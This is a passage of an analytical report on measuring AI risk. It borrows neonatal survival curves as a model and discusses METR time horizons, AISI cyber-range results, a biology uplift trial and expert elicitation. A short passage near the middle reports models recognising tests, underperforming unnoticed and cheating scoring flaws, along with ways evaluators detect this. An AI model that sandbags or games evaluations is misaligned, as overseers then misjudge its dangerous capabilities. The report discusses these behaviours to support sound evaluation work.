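"Low" has no agreed numerical meaning. In the previous section's example, the company and the government have thresholds of 2% and 0.2%. Both could accept that a risk is "low" and still not know whether to act. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but they still give the headline rating for misalignment as a word.

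### What the laws require

Several laws now build on these voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Incident reports could eventually supply some of the outcome data that evaluators lack, if someone also counts how often people use the models.

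The European Union has a Code of Practice under its AI Act for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to show how it meets the requirements of the Code and SB 53. The framework sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm, but the framework describes every tier in words, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and gives no probability for any of them. OpenAI evidently believes that a company can comply with both the Code and SB 53 without publishing a numerical estimate of the risk.

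## What could take the place of the gestational week for AI models?

Doctors can estimate gestational age before birth. A week is the same length in every hospital and decade, and survival rises steeply with gestational age. An outcome curve for AI models needs a scale with similar properties, but no candidate has all of them.

### Compute, scores and the hardest task solved

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, looks most like gestational age. It has a natural unit and no upper limit, and a developer knows it before testing the model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model could match one from two years earlier with a ninth of the compute. Neonatal curves also shift as care improves, but a curve based on compute would probably go out of date much faster.

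A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures ability more directly, but only over a narrow range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

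Another option is the hardest task a model can solve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used this scale for hacking exercises, ranking them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for the five exercises ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The ranking suits AI models fairly well, because a model that solves a slow exercise has usually solved the quicker ones too.

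This scale is weak because it uses the maximum difficulty a model reaches, which rises with the number of tries. A model with a 5% chance on each of ten very hard tasks has a 40% chance of solving at least one. To avoid this, evaluators would have to require reliable success, which means measuring a success rate at each level of difficulty.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers solved a similar problem with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its basic formula is the logistic function from the first section in a more general form:

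P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

Ho and colleagues used this formula to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They estimated an ability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The table applies the formula to these two models and three invented tests, all with *a* = 4. For the medium test, GPT-5's chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−4 × 0.15)), or 65%.

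| Invented test | Difficulty *b* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 92% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 2.5 | 3% | 65% |
| Hard | 4.5 | Under 0.001% | 0.06% |

GPT-5's odds of success are 67 times GPT-4's on all three tests, but only the medium test makes the difference obvious. Someone who saw only the easy test's results might conclude that the models were nearly alike.

The numbers on such a scale have no meaning by themselves, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the predictions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the scale for a hidden quantity like this is arbitrary. *Position* (2025) adds that θ is not a model's accuracy on a test, and that people who confuse the two can easily misread the results.

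### Time horizons and combined indices

METR makes the ability scale meaningful by measuring difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes professionals when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It does not measure how long the model works.

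The method uses the logistic formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so each doubling of task length lowers the log of the odds of success by the same amount. An invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours and *a* = 0.6 per doubling would complete 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also large in METR's data. The gap also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

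Time horizons are easy to understand, but they have become hard to measure. In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

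Errors in the human times matter more for an outcome curve than for METR's trend in time horizons, because reading a model's chance of success off a curve requires knowing the curve's position on the scale. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But it also found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

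The time a task takes a human also predicts AI success much better for software than for some other work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites studies that found only a weak relationship for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon measured on software would therefore be a poor scale for measuring how much a model can help with biological weapons.

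Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index using the method of Ho and colleagues. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them. An index can cover a far wider range than one benchmark, and Ho and colleagues can roughly translate it into human time:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69θ − 4.58)

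This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with about 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's data.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single index cannot fully describe a model's abilities. They found that a recent Claude model did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, while several did worse on one that uses images. A model could likewise be average overall but unusually good at hacking. For dangerous abilities, the most promising scale is probably a separate index for each domain, combining only hacking tests or only biology tests. Where human time predicts success well, evaluators can convert the index into hours to make it easier to understand.

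### One model on many tasks, or many models on one task

The logistic formula produces two outcome curves, depending on whether ability or difficulty is held fixed. The first shows how one model's chance of success falls as tasks get harder. METR uses curves of this kind to estimate time horizons. The second shows how the chance of success on one kind of task rises from weaker models to stronger ones.

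The neonatal curve compares babies of different maturity who all face the same challenge, survival. A curve for AI models can likewise compare different models on the same challenge, which helps a regulator judge how much more dangerous the next model could be. It can also show how one model does on harder and harder challenges, which helps a developer decide what that model may do.

In the simplest version of the formula, where *a* is the same for every model and task, the two curves are mirror images because raising a model's ability by one unit has the same effect as making the task one unit easier. But a scale in hours can stretch or squeeze the curve. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than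 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A scale can be useful even if its steps are unequal. Doctors use weeks of gestation, although an extra week adds far more to survival at 22 weeks than at 26. The practical problem with the flat stretch is that a slight change in a model's ability, or chance variation in its test results, can move its horizon from 5 minutes to 20. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the success rate at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, which would show how little had changed.

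### Three outcomes

Evaluators also need to define the vertical axis of the curve. They can count how often a model completes a test task, how often a person succeeds with the model's help, or how often harm occurs in the world.

| Outcome | How to observe it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a test task | Run the test and count | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| A person succeeds with its help | Trials with and without the model, or expert estimates | Trials are slow and must stop short of real harm |
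| Harm occurs in the world | Incident records | Victims don't report everything, and few attackers report failures |

The first outcome is the easiest to observe, and the next section covers the measured success rates. METR runs each model six times on every task, usually over one to two weeks. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. Real work is messier, and METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap in METR's new tests. When models designed evaluations for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

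The same gap shows up in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Estimates derived from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported from its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the tasks differ and the estimates rely on extrapolation, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

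A person's success with a model's help is closer to what governments fear. Murray and colleagues could not observe this for a criminal group, so they asked experts to estimate it. Only seven experts answered every question.

Actual harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year worldwide. The two figures cover different places and costs, but much of the harm clearly goes unreported. A later section discusses whether anyone can estimate real-world harm from test results.

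### Where the comparison with premature babies breaks down

Neonatal curves are based on thousands of babies, but only a few AI models exist at any level of ability. Even the 733 model versions that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places on one scale include many that are closely related. Repeated testing is the best answer to this shortage, because a model can take a test thousands of times, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out. This gives a success rate for each model, rather than the single survival or death recorded for each baby, so a few models can provide a few precise points on the curve.

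However, evaluators learn much less from six runs of one task than from single runs of six different tasks, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would be if each run were independent. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

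A more serious problem is that a new leading model usually scores above all earlier ones, so the curve has no data where the model's developer most needs them. Doctors had the same problem at 22 weeks, but they knew the outcomes at later weeks well. The curve is more useful for models that follow the leading ones, because when a smaller company reaches a level that others passed a year earlier, the measurements already exist.

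The worst harms from AI may never have occurred, so evaluators may not be able to count them as neonatal researchers count deaths. But they can stage parts of an attack on practice systems, much as earthquake engineers simulate collapses. An absence of harm is also informative if someone has counted the attempts; otherwise, "no attack has succeeded" is compatible with almost any success rate. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeded, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

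Unlike weeks of pregnancy, benchmarks become less useful as measures over time. The best remedy is to do what exam boards do and repeat some questions from year to year so that scores stay comparable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this with ten anchor benchmarks that link older and newer models. It fixes the scale with those before adding newer benchmarks, so that a recent test with few results can't distort the whole scale. This works reasonably well in the middle of the range but less well at the top, because few models do well on the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of those tests for this reason.

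A survival estimate concerns one baby, whereas millions of people can use the same AI model. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts a year give a 63% chance of at least one success. Developers should therefore publish the rate and not just a verdict, so that people can multiply it by the number of attempts they expect. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm per year this way, then adjust it by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public online access, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

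Multiplication has limits, though. A more capable model may attract more attackers, so the number of attempts can rise along with the success rate. Attackers can also affect each other's chances of success, whereas babies in different hospitals don't affect each other's survival. If one person publishes a way around a model's refusals, everyone's chance rises on the same day.

Finally, an AI model may recognise a test and change its result, which a baby can't do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its newest model showed more signs of recognising tests, and GPT-6 Astra could already underperform unnoticed. Models can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which makes their score too high. METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* discusses the case as an example of cheating.

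The two errors need different remedies. Cheating leaves traces in the record of a run, and METR has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a result. A success that passes this check proves that the model has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, so if a model may be holding back, evaluators should treat the curve as a minimum estimate of what it can do.

A combined index can help detect deliberate underperformance. Evaluators can predict a model's hacking score from its other results and investigate if the real score is far lower. But some models are just weaker in one area, and a model that held back on every test would not stand out. Evaluators could also count outcomes in everyday use, where the model has no test to recognise. However, few people attempt dangerous tasks there, and the developer's safeguards block many of those who do.

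### What carries over from neonatal medicine

Active treatment has two counterparts for AI models, and they push the results in opposite directions.

One candidate is the effort that evaluators put into testing. Like an untreated baby at 22 weeks, a model with poor tools or too little time will do worse than it could. METR therefore tries each model on a small practice set first and chooses the software that suits it best. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. A curve should be reported with details of this effort, because a low success rate after a week of careful preparation is better evidence of safety than the same rate after an afternoon of preparation.

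The other counterpart is safeguards, which lower the rate of harm without making the model less able. The neonatal identity for treated and untreated babies has a close parallel:

success per attempt = (share past the safeguards × success with the model) + (share blocked × success without it)

Suppose safeguards stop 90% of attempts, attackers succeed 40% of the time with the model's help, and blocked attackers still succeed 5% of the time without it. The overall rate is 10% × 40% + 90% × 5%, or 8.5%. If somebody steals the model's weights and removes the safeguards, the rate rises to 40%. A company that published only the 8.5% would hide how much that rate depends on the safeguards. Murray and colleagues separated the effect of the model's abilities from the effect of safeguards by asking their experts only about attackers who already had access to those abilities.

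The denominator matters as much for AI as it does for births at 22 weeks. Suppose a million people use a model in a year, 200 of them attempt an attack five times each, and ten of them succeed once each. The success rate is 1% per attempt, 5% per attacker and 0.001% per user, and there are ten successful attacks a year. A company that wants to look safe would quote the rate per user. BAPM's rule is to fit the denominator to the decision, so engineers comparing two safeguards should use the rate per attempt, while a government deciding how much harm to prepare for needs the number of successful attacks per year.

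## What do success rates across successive AI models show?

The closest equivalent to a neonatal survival table for AI models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that has tested successive models on the same simulated attack. The target is The Last Ones, a cyber range (a practice network where testers can stage attacks safely). Taking over the network requires 32 steps in sequence, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts each run already inside the network and works without human help.

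### Ten runs per model

Anterola and colleagues collected results for six models from AISI's reports, an OpenAI system card and a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues. The last column below adds exact 95% intervals.

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
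| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%. Ten failures can't support that figure. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and even a model that succeeded one time in five would do so 11% of the time. After *n* runs without a success, the upper end of the interval is

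1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

This drops below 5% only at 72 runs. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 in model usage, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 72 runs would have cost about $6,100, plus staff time.

The results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview aren't clearly different either. If both models had the same chance of success, a gap at least as wide as two successes against six would still occur about 17% of the time. Evaluators would need around 25 runs of each model to have a good chance of telling a 20% success rate from a 60% one.

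AISI's reports change several rows of the table. AISI stopped many runs of the older models at 10 million tokens, a tenth of the full budget. (A token is a short piece of text, and the budget limits how many a model can use in one run.) *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. Only five runs of Opus 4.5 and five of GPT-5.3 Codex went up to 100 million, so the fair count for each is 0 of 5, with an upper limit of 52%. GPT-4o never had a large enough budget either, but it averaged only 1.7 of the 32 steps, so it was very unlikely to finish even with a larger one.

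The row for Mythos Preview combines two versions of the model. The version AISI tested in April averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. A newer one finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That paper also lists three completions for GPT-5.5 instead of two. The lower figure matches AISI's first announcement, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The extra success moves the interval for GPT-5.5 from 3–56% to 7–65%, so the discrepancy matters little. The two versions of Mythos Preview are a bigger problem for anyone drawing a curve, because versions with the same name can belong at different points on the scale.

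The pooled runs show that success rates almost certainly rose in spring 2026, though ten runs are too few to place any one model precisely on the curve. The six models before Mythos Preview finished none of their 40 full-budget runs, while GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview together finished 5 of 20. If success had been equally likely in all 60 runs, all five completions would have fallen among the newer models' runs only about 0.3% of the time.

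Later models have come close to the limit of what the range can measure. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. By then, the news site TechInformed reports, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most successful closed models had finished six and seven runs out of ten. The interval for seven out of ten is 35–93%. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most capable models.

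### Why steps rise before completions

The average number of steps rose from 1.7 to 11 and then 16 before any model finished the range. A long chain of steps tends to produce this pattern, because the chance of finishing is a product:

P(finish) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₃₂

Each *p* is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues point out that this product follows from the rules of probability and needs no further assumption about how the steps depend on each other.

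The table shows how steep the resulting curve is if a model has the same chance of failing at every step and a run ends at the first failure. The chance of failing at each step halves from one row to the next.

| Chance of failing at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

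The first halving more than doubles the number of steps but raises the chance of finishing to only 3%, so ten runs would usually include no completions. Two more halvings raise the chance of finishing to 44%. An evaluator who counted only completions would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the model's reliability had improved steadily.

The real results fit this simple version only loosely. An average of 16 steps, as for Opus 4.6, would imply a 22% chance of finishing, and an average of 22 would imply 46%. At those rates, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview should have finished about 11 of their 30 runs, but they finished five or six. This is probably because the later steps are harder. TechInformed reports that they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Average steps are therefore a useful early warning, but converting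 them into a chance of finishing by assuming that all steps are equally hard will probably overestimate that chance.

Why a model stops also matters for predicting how far the next one will get. GLM-5.2, the strongest model with freely downloadable weights that AISI had tested by June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from this whether the model lacked a skill that the next step required or could not keep up a long plan. If it lacked a skill, the next model could gain that skill and jump well past step 11, whereas progress on keeping up a long plan would probably be more gradual. Publishing the step at which each run stopped would help readers tell these explanations apart, since runs should stop at the same step if a skill is missing and at varying steps if the model is generally unreliable.

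### The same model on a larger budget

A success rate on the range also depends on how many tokens the model may use. On AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model finishes 20% of its runs with 100 million tokens and gains 10 points per doubling. It would finish 10% with 50 million and 40% with 400 million. At $85 per 100 million tokens, raising the success rate from 20% to 40% would increase the cost of a run from $85 to $340. AISI cautions that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

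A model may fail a task in several short runs that it could finish in one long run with the same total number of tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many as one run of 100 million, but no model AISI tested would have finished The Last Ones within 10 million. A report that gives only the total number of tokens used in testing therefore omits an important detail, the length of each run.

The effect is just as large on shorter tasks. AISI also estimates 80% time horizons from a set of self-contained hacking exercises. It reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so the budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

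AISI concludes that a model's capability is a curve over computing budget, and that if the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. The budget is therefore one of the conditions of an outcome curve, as the presence of an intensive care unit is for premature babies. The six rows of the first table come from runs with different budgets, so they don't strictly belong on one curve.

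The pattern may not hold for every kind of task. On a benchmark of health questions, all the models AISI tested stopped improving within their usual budgets. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that advises a person in a laboratory has fewer chances to check its work.

### A harder network and a sharper jump

AISI built a harder range, called Zero Energy, because The Last Ones had little room left to measure improvement. The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planned way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that building Zero Energy took five months and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

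| Model | Completions | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Even a perfect record in 12 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of one in four. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out runs that did not finish, which can overstate the model's success rate. If there had been one such run and AISI had counted it as a failure, the result would have been 11 of 12, with an interval of 62–99.8%. Whether to count an unfinished run depends on why it stopped, because a run that was going badly is evidence about the model and a crash in the test software is not.

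The completion counts don't distinguish the two Astra models, but judging by the medians, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and about 40% of the money that the other model did. When almost every run succeeds, evaluators can still compare models by how much time and money each success takes. AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

On this network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every finished run. Success rates rose much less between the same two models in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy level, 15% to 30% on the medium level and 17% to 39% on the hard level. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

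The two sets of results can both be right, because Zero Energy is one target and Irregular's figures average over many. For example, ten networks might each require a different level of ability to take over. As models improved, success on each network would jump from 0% to 100%, but the average over all ten would rise in steps of 10 percentage points. Companies differ in how well they protect themselves, so a curve for companies in general should be flatter than a curve for any single range.

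However, Irregular's figures don't fit a single ability scale well. In the simplest version of the logistic formula, a stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor at every level of difficulty. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the odds rose about tenfold on the easy challenges, but only two- to threefold on the medium and hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so human difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI model. Some of these differences may be due to chance if there were few challenges at each level.

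### What the test networks leave out

AISI's networks differ from real ones in ways that mostly make an attack easier. The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy also had nobody watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Nobody knows how much either of these raised the success rate. But an attack that takes a median of 15 hours would give an alert security team a fair amount of time to notice.

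*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore estimate how often the models succeed when nothing blocks them, which is only one term in the previous section's formula for success per attempt. This term matters most for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor what they do. AISI estimated in July 2026 that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. Testing closed models without safeguards could therefore produce a curve that shows, months ahead, what people will be able to do with open ones.

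AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network, so the models' success rates also don't show how many people would give such an instruction, or whether a model would ever start an attack without one.

Although some omissions make the models look more dangerous, others make them look less so. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more than 100 million tokens, and an attacker might find better tools than the evaluators used. Success rates against real companies could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rates, which are most useful for comparing models tested under the same conditions.

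### Novices in a laboratory

In the cyber ranges, the model does the work itself, but the main worry about biological weapons is that a model could help a person do something they otherwise couldn't. Evaluators can measure this only by recruiting people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and were trained only in safety and in using AI.

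Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
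| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| 95% interval | 1.4–12.8% | 2.2–14.7% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but there were only nine successes in total, too few to draw a firm conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. As with a no-observed-adverse-effect level from a small animal study, "no significant difference" here may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect.

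Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Fewer participants succeeded, and at the observed rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished. It is still the trial's best available estimate, and it makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on such tasks unlikely.

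As on the cyber range, progress was clearer in the individual steps than in full completions. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people start and get further without making them noticeably more likely to finish. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos convey hand skills better than text does.

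The people in the trial may not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. However, those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Some things were also easier in the trial than in reality, because the laboratory already had the equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do.

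The trial provides one point on an outcome curve, for novices with AI, and a baseline for novices without it. It can't show the curve's slope, because all the participants with AI had access to roughly the same generation of models. The one point is also slightly imprecise, because GPT-5 became available to these participants about two weeks before the trial ended. To get a second point, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with newer models and similar people.

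The data point also went out of date quickly. The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. AISI estimated at the time that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Nobody has shown that models' help with laboratory work improves at that pace, but a trial of mid-2025 models can't refute Anthropic's judgement that its 2026 models reach the lower weapons threshold.

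Repeating such a trial is far harder than repeating a run on a cyber range. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions and together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers could use fewer participants if they chose the number of steps completed as the main outcome in advance, although the trial suggests that people who complete more steps do not necessarily finish.

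## Can test results be turned into probabilities of real harm?

Evaluators can count how often a model takes over a practice network, but they can't stage real crimes to measure the harm. Researchers who want a probability of harm therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability estimates from specialists. Murray and colleagues used it to estimate the chance that a crime group succeeds at one step of an attack, depending on the hardest hacking exercise its AI model can solve. These estimates are the closest AI equivalent of a neonatal survival table.

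### One step of one attack

The exercises came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking problems. In the scenario, a crime group attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would create and deploy working malware, assuming it had completed the earlier steps and could use all of the model's abilities. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI, and the experts started from that figure.

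The two-hour workshop took place online. For each of five exercises, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The table averages the final estimates of the five experts whose complete answers appear in their appendix. Two more experts answered only the first two questions, and including them would change the means for those questions by less than a percentage point.

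| Hardest exercise the model can solve, by time of the fastest human team | Mean of five experts | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with early 2025 models, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The estimates did not rise between the second and third exercises, although the third took the fastest team three times as long as the second. One expert thought the third exercise was more tedious than difficult.

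The two groups disagreed about what the exercises show. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Trials that measure people's success with and without a model might settle this disagreement, but more hacking exercises wouldn't.

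The five experts' answers are closer to two opinions than to five. All three experts in Group A said 70% or more and both in Group B said 38%, so the mean of 58% in the last row doesn't represent any expert's view. Discussion also seems to have pushed the groups apart. On the fourth exercise, the gap between them grew from 18 points to 25 after they talked, because Group A's members moved towards their own highest estimates.

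Some experts were tempted to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well defended the company was, or whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. If experts made different assumptions about these details, their estimates could easily differ by several points.

Current models now fall in the table's last row. Anterola and colleagues put the best Cybench score at about 93% and reject the benchmark as an indicator because it is saturated. Taken literally, the last row means that a crime group with unrestricted access to a current model succeeds at this step about 2.3 times as often as one without AI. Nobody has checked whether that is true, and the estimate would be the same for a much stronger model.

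### From one step to annual losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend the approach from one step to whole attacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
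3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI.
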